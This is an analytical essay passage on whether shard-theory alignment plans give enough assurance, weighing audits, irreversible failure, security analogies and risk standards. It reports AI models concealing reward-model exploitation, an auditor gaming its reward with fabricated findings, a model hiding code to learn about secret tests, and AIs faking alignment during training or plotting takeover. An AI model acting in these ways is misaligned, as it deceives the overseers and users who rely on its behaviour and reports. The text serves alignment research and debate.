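More runs don't help with failures that tests can't detect. In 2025, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, even when it knew that users wouldn't want this, and to conceal that it was doing so. Anthropic taught the model about a list of errors that reward models supposedly make. The model then exploited five errors that it hadn't been trained to exploit, and new ones introduced later. Four teams tried to discover what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, and the team that failed didn't have access to the model's training data or internals. Sheshadri,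 Gupta and colleagues (2025) later released a replica so that others could practise on it.

A clean audit is more reassuring when the auditors are better at finding hidden goals. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 10% of models have a hidden goal and that auditors never raise a false alarm. If they catch 75% of hidden goals, a model that passes has a 2.7% chance of having one. If they catch only 10%, the chance is 9.1%, close to the original 10%.

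Automated audits may be nearer the second case when a model has learned to resist them. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) cites evidence that developers' auditing systems largely fail against models that other researchers have deliberately hardened. Rosu and Wang trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit more effectively. At first it gamed its reward by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established. It improved once a judge compared pairs of investigations and some of the models it investigated had no hidden problems. It eventually matched the larger Claude Opus 4.6 at auditing and almost never accused a model that had no hidden problems.

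Implanting beliefs about the grader may also stop working. One reader asked whether the method works partly because no developer yet uses it in training, so models have had no reason to become suspicious of such documents. Højmark and colleagues found no clear sign of suspicion in their transcripts, but a future model might learn it. Apollo Research has made evaluations of current models its second priority for a similar reason, writing in *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that they "cannot tell us what the next generation of models will do". It now mainly studies how trends in training, such as reinforcement learning on longer tasks, affect the chance that scheming will arise.

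## Whether a good typical outcome is enough when failure is irreversible

A company that finds a hidden goal in its model can usually withdraw the model and train another. Critics of shard theory worry most about a failure after which nobody could do that. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An AI with bad values and enough ability could do permanent harm, for example by killing everyone or by taking control of the future away from people.
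2. Such an AI might search for flaws in its values, its training or its safeguards, so even rare flaws could be disastrous.
3. Nobody knows how often a given method of training would produce an AI like this.
4. Developers therefore need more assurance than a belief that their plan will probably work.

### What permanence changes

Even the average-case standard gives developers reason to be very careful about permanent harm. Suppose that a year's delay would lower the chance of an AI killing everyone from 5% to 3%. With 8 billion people alive, the delay would save 160 million lives in expectation, without counting anyone born later. (Delay may also cost lives, since about 60 million people die each year and a safe AI might have saved some of them.)

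A permanent failure also puts an end to learning from mistakes. If a method goes wrong in 1% of training runs and developers can undo the damage, they can study each failure and improve the method. If they can't undo it, and they do 50 independent runs, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

Pope thinks a method that works 99% of the time is very close to a full solution, because developers could train several AIs and have them check one another. If three AIs each had an independent 1% chance of bad values, at least two of them would have bad values only about 0.03% of the time. But if half of that 1% comes from a flaw in the method that affects every AI at once, the risk can't fall below 0.5%, however many AIs the developers add. AIs that learn from the same data and rewards probably share many of their flaws.

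Whether people could recover from a failure also depends on how suddenly AI improves. Pope expects fairly smooth progress, with AIs that are better than people at some tasks and worse at others, so developers might find bad values in systems too weak to do lasting harm. Finding them early helps only if stronger systems fail in similar ways, but a stronger system may be able to hide a failure that a weaker one would reveal.

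### Is alignment like computer security?

A flaw that only one ordinary user in a million would run into can ruin a security system, because attackers look for such flaws. Yudkowsky thinks alignment researchers need the habits of mind that security experts developed in response, which he calls the security mindset.

Pope replied in 2023 that security is a poor model for machine learning. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks will soon block almost none because attackers adapt to it, but gradient descent is not an adversary, so a training method that produces good values 99% of the time doesn't get worse with use. Some users do attack a chatbot after its release by trying to trick it, but the chatbot itself doesn't steer ordinary conversations towards inputs that would make it misbehave.

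Pope also pointed out that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin other technologies. Researchers can swap neighbouring layers of a network with little loss of performance, or join parts of two separately trained networks. Swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a security hole, and a rocket may explode if someone doubles the size of its fuel tanks.

These examples are good evidence that intuitions from security and rocketry don't apply to random changes to a network. They are weaker evidence about values, because a network could keep nearly all of its performance after such a change and still behave differently in a few important situations.

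Pope also complains that alignment researchers seldom agree on whether someone has broken a proposal. In 2001, for example, Bill Hibbard suggested rewarding AIs when people's faces and voices showed happiness. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the universe with tiny smiley faces. Pope doubted that Hibbard's scheme would work, but didn't think this objection refuted it, because the objection relies on a disputed belief about what reinforcement learning produces.

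Experiments can be just as inconclusive. One researcher built an example in which gradient descent produced a self-reinforcing pattern that took over the search. Ulisse Mini, who also worked on the maze network, reran the example with 1,000 dimensions instead of 16 and got very different results. People still disagreed about what the example showed about real networks.

Pope is right about this difference, but it also makes an alignment plan harder to trust. Cryptographers trust a cipher largely because many experts have tried to break it and failed. If experts can't agree on what would count as breaking an alignment plan, it is much less reassuring that nobody has clearly broken it.

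### When training could produce an adversary

Pope accepts that a bad enough failure would create an adversary, the misaligned AI itself. Developers should therefore aim for methods that don't create hostile AIs, and Pope thinks a method that would withstand any hostile intelligence is probably impossible.

A misaligned AI becomes an adversary once it understands that people are training or testing it, has a goal they would want to remove, and can plan around them. This could happen well before training ends. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), by Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, describes three ways it might happen. The table gives the probability he assigned in early 2024 to each becoming a catastrophic problem.

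| Source of misalignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| Larger-scale pretraining by itself | 5–10% |
| Reinforcement learning that brings out a misaligned persona, or character, from pretraining | 10–15% |
| Reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world | 20–25% |

By late 2025 Hubinger had lowered his figure for pretraining to 1–5%. With that figure, and if the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 29–39%. (They may well overlap, which would change the total.)

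Hubinger worries most about training AIs for long tasks. Companies have strong economic reasons to do this for jobs like running a business, where money and influence are useful for almost any purpose. He expects enough of this training to produce coherent agents with long-term goals, most of which would behave well during training to keep those goals. Rewarding good results would then no longer change the goals, which could be almost anything. The AI would be plotting against the developers, so it would not help that gradient descent has no such intent.

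Pope and Belrose argued in a 2023 essay that gradient descent would tend to dismantle a secret plan, since the network could use the same circuits to do its tasks better. Byrnes replied in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023) that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it. He suspects this is because brains edit desires by a cruder method than gradient descent, so his example applies mainly to AIs that learn as brains do. In a language model, the pressure to remove a secret plan would depend on how much the plan reduces performance, which would be very little if the model seldom needed to think about it.

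Limiting the length of training tasks may not offer much protection either. Shah has suggested that AIs won't learn to take over the world if companies train them on tasks that last a month at most, because a takeover would take longer. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, rejected this in 80,000 Hours' *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives* (2026). He said that a plan lasting several years may consist of steps that each take less than a week. An AI that has learned to do such steps and correct its own errors might be able to put them together.

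GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its submissions to learn about secret tests, so it may already be a limited kind of adversary. Nobody has shown that it had a long-term goal, but developers who rely on secret tests already have to expect models to look for ways around them.

### A list of security assumptions

Soares liked Chan's summary of shard theory enough to offer him $3,000 for it, and suggested several improvements. One was a list of security assumptions, meaning the things that a plan critically depends on. Soares's examples included an AI's inability to tell training from deployment and the willingness of leading companies to adopt a particular method. For a plan based on shard theory, the list might be:

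- The most powerful AIs will come from pretraining and reinforcement learning, or from something very similar.
- Pretraining will give the AI the concept that its developers want it to value.
- Rewards will attach the AI's values to that concept more strongly than to pleasing the grader.
- The AI will acquire those values before it can fake them.
- The values will keep their influence as the AI reflects and becomes more capable.
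- The companies that build the most powerful AIs will use the method competently.

The assumption about concepts looks fairly safe for language models, which can already discuss human values in detail. The assumption about the grader looks much less safe after the o3 experiments. Timing is also a problem, because language models learn about training and deception before reinforcement learning begins. Nobody has tested the reflection assumption on an AI that can rewrite itself.

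The assumptions could all hold without developers being able to tell that they do, so a plan could succeed even if no one had good reason to expect it to.

### Whether it works and whether anyone can know

Turner made this distinction in the comments on *Shard theory alignment has important, often-overlooked free parameters*. Asked how anyone would learn that value formation is robust, he answered that it could be robust without his knowing it. He therefore says "It is not known to me that I know how to solve alignment" instead of saying that he doesn't know how.

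If training reliably gives AIs values that include caring about people, it will do so whether or not anyone has proved it. So critics who point out that shard theorists can't guarantee success haven't shown that the plan will fail.

But the author showed in reply that ignorance can also make failure more likely. Any method is robust only to some range of choices, and developers who misunderstand the problem may choose something outside that range without noticing. If a plan depends on ten independent choices and the chance of getting each one right falls from 99% to 90%, the chance of getting them all right falls from about 90% to about 35%.

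Turner's claim in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* also leaves this gap, because his plan could work for "some foreseeably good design choices" even if most developers would make different ones.

How much assurance people need depends on the decision. A researcher choosing a project can reasonably pursue a theory that is merely promising, because being wrong would waste only a few years. A company deciding whether to train an AI that nobody could later stop needs much better evidence.

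Hubinger calls the company's problem "one-shotting alignment". Developers may have to design a training process that they trust in advance, because the finished AI will do work too complex for people to check or can fake good behaviour. He expects the best evidence to come from model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned in ways they can measure. Researchers could use them to learn which kinds of training prevent or remove the misalignment. This would not be proof, but it would be much better evidence than observing that ordinary models usually behave well.

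Asking AIs to explain their work may not be enough. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't studied them. Irving said one winning strategy was to give a complicated false argument whose flaw neither debater could find. The honest debater could say that something was wrong but not where, so the false argument seemed unanswerable. An AI could win a judge's approval in the same way, and Irving said there was still no good solution.

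### An optimistic model and a pessimistic one

People who can't tell which theory of training is right have to allow for several. Suppose that someone has 80% credence, or degree of belief, in an optimistic model on which the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and 20% credence in a pessimistic model on which it is 50%. The total risk is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50% = 0.8% + 10% = 10.8%

About 93% of the total risk comes from the pessimistic model, which this person thinks is probably wrong. Eliminating all the risk under the optimistic model would reduce the total only to 10%. A safeguard that halved the risk under the pessimistic model would reduce it to 5.8%, even if it did nothing under the optimistic one.

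The same arithmetic shows how confident someone with a low estimate has to be. Pope put the chance of doom at about 5% in 2023. If the pessimistic model carries a 50% risk, a total of 5% leaves room for at most 10% credence in that model, even if the optimistic model carries no risk at all. Later in 2023 Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%, which leaves room for at most 2%. (The two estimates may not be comparable, since the later one was joint and "doom" can include outcomes other than extinction.)

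Byrnes thought 1% was too low, partly because it left out what people might do. Even if there were an easy way to make AI safe, some people would want an AI that pursues a goal relentlessly, perhaps to win a war or make money, and others would build one out of curiosity. He also argued that the essay's reasoning applies only to AIs trained much like current language models. An AI that kept learning while it thought, as people do, would change during the experiments meant to test it.

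Both points are reasons to give more weight to pessimistic models. The first applies even if shard theory is entirely correct, because the theory predicts what a certain kind of training produces, and the risk to the world also depends on how many developers use it.

Good behaviour in today's AIs lowers the estimated risk only to the extent that bad behaviour was likely on the pessimistic model. Suppose an AI passes a test that it had a 99% chance of passing on the optimistic model and a 90% chance on the pessimistic one. Credence in the pessimistic model falls only from 20% to about 18.5%, and the total risk from 10.8% to about 10.1%. If the chance of passing on the pessimistic model had been 10%, the total risk would fall to about 2.2%. The most useful tests are therefore those where the chance of passing differs most between the two models.

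### Adversaria and Basinland

Irving named two such possibilities in a talk in October 2025, when he was chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, written mainly by Edmund Lau, sets out his argument. In one of the two, Adversaria, capable AIs find and exploit any gap between what developers specified and what they meant. Safeguards there have to withstand the worst case, and partial solutions are dangerous because they make people feel safer than they are.

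In Basinland, alignment is difficult but nothing is working against the developers. Training has many basins of attraction, regions of behaviour that an AI tends to settle into once it gets near them. If developers can get an AI close to a good basin, further training and help from other AIs can bring it the rest of the way. Some errors don't matter, and several partial solutions can add up to a complete one, but Irving still doesn't describe Basinland as safe.

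The contrast follows a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, which described five worlds we might live in, depending on which assumptions about hard problems are true. Alignment differs because the choice of training may help determine which world people end up in. A company that rewards AIs for gaining power over long periods might create Adversaria, while one that uses AIs for narrower tasks might stay in Basinland. So the 80% and 20% in the calculation above may partly depend on what developers do.

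Shard theorists are in effect betting on Basinland, but some people far more worried than Pope also hope to reach it. Hubinger wants good character to be a "robust, stable basin of attraction", with as large a buffer around it as possible, since some part of any complex training process will probably push the AI in a bad direction. He suggests teaching a model about a whole set of good traits and then rewarding the ones easiest to check, in the hope that the others will follow. This is close to Turner's idea of attaching values to concepts the model already has.

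Hubinger also thinks that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he worries that the hard parts of the problem are still to come. People can still check most of what these models do, and the misaligned personas found so far have been easy to spot, often because the bad reasoning appeared in the models' written output. He expects this to change, partly because more capable models will be better at playing characters who hide what they want. One reader objected that today's models are already relevant evidence, since they show that intelligence needn't involve ruthless optimisation. That is a fair reply to anyone who expected every intelligent system to be ruthless, but Hubinger is mainly concerned with training that had hardly begun when he wrote.

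Irving also doubts how far the evidence extends. He thinks the AI companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will, because all of the evidence comes from AIs that are in many ways below human level. His example is Sparrow, an early DeepMind chatbot that had learned to avoid racist answers to factual questions. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write horribly racist poems. More capable models may generalise better, but Irving thinks companies rely on this too much.

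People who expect alignment "by default" may think that greater intelligence brings good values, that companies will make AI safe because customers won't buy dangerous products, or that ordinary concern among employees and regulators will be enough. Shard theorists don't need any of these claims, and the first conflicts with their view that values depend on what training rewards. To avoid bad values, Pope advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions, but admits that this isn't easy. Even if careful training typically turns out well, the default outcome could still be bad if many developers are careless.

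### Standards between the average and the worst case

Developers don't have to choose between a low average and a guarantee. They could limit the probability of very large harms:

P(h ≥ t) ≤ δ

Here h is the harm, t is the size at which it counts as a catastrophe, and δ is the highest acceptable probability. This standard allows for conceivable but extremely unlikely failures, so describing such a failure isn't enough to reject a plan. It also prevents a developer from offsetting a substantial chance of catastrophe with large benefits.

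Stating such a limit is much easier than showing that a plan meets it. If δ is one in 10,000, a developer would need about 30,000 independent training runs without a catastrophe to be 95% confident of meeting the limit, far more than anyone could afford for the largest models.

Another option is expected shortfall, which banks use to measure financial losses. It is the average harm in the worst few per cent of cases. Suppose a plan does no harm 99% of the time, 10 units of harm 0.9% of the time, and 1,000 units 0.1% of the time. Its expected shortfall over the worst 1% of cases is 109 units.

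| Measure | Harm |
|---|---|
| Average over all cases | 1.09 |
| Average over the worst 10% | 10.9 |
| Average over the worst 1% | 109 |
| Worst case | 1,000 |

Someone who cares more about rare disasters can use a smaller percentage, which moves the measure from the average towards the worst case. The measure still requires probability estimates, which are least reliable for the rare cases that matter most.

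Developers who doubt the probabilities themselves could average over outcomes within each model of training and then take the worst result among the models they consider credible. In the earlier example, this gives a risk of 50% instead of 10.8%. The standard protects against misplaced confidence in the optimistic model, but it depends heavily on which models count as credible. If developers stopped considering the pessimistic model credible, the figure would drop from 50% to 1%.

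### How much to entrust to an imperfect AI

The required standard also depends on what the AI can do. Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, consider when it is rational to hand decisions over to an AI whose values may be wrong. They weigh its values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. Handing over decisions in every context requires the AI to have nearly perfect values and people to trust its judgment completely. But handing over decisions in one particular context can be the best choice even if the AI is significantly misaligned, because it may know more than people do or have better options.

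To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that a correct decision is worth 1 and an honest mistake is worth 0. A person decides correctly 60% of the time, for an average of 0.6. An AI pursues some goal of its own in 5% of cases, at a loss of L, and in the other 95% it tries to help and is correct 90% of the time. Its average is

0.95 × 0.9 − 0.05 × L = 0.855 − 0.05L

If the AI can do little damage and L is 2, the average is about 0.76, so the person should let it decide. If it controls something important and L is 100, the average is about −4.1. The AI is worth using only if L is below 5.1.

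The AI's values are the same in both cases, so a developer who can't improve them could still make the AI worth using by limiting what it controls. This gives shard theorists a reasonable way to use an AI whose values are good in most situations, as long as people can undo its mistakes. The limits must also hold when the AI is pursuing its own goal. If the AI could use a narrow job to gain money, copy itself or get into other systems, the developer would have to calculate L from everything it might eventually control.
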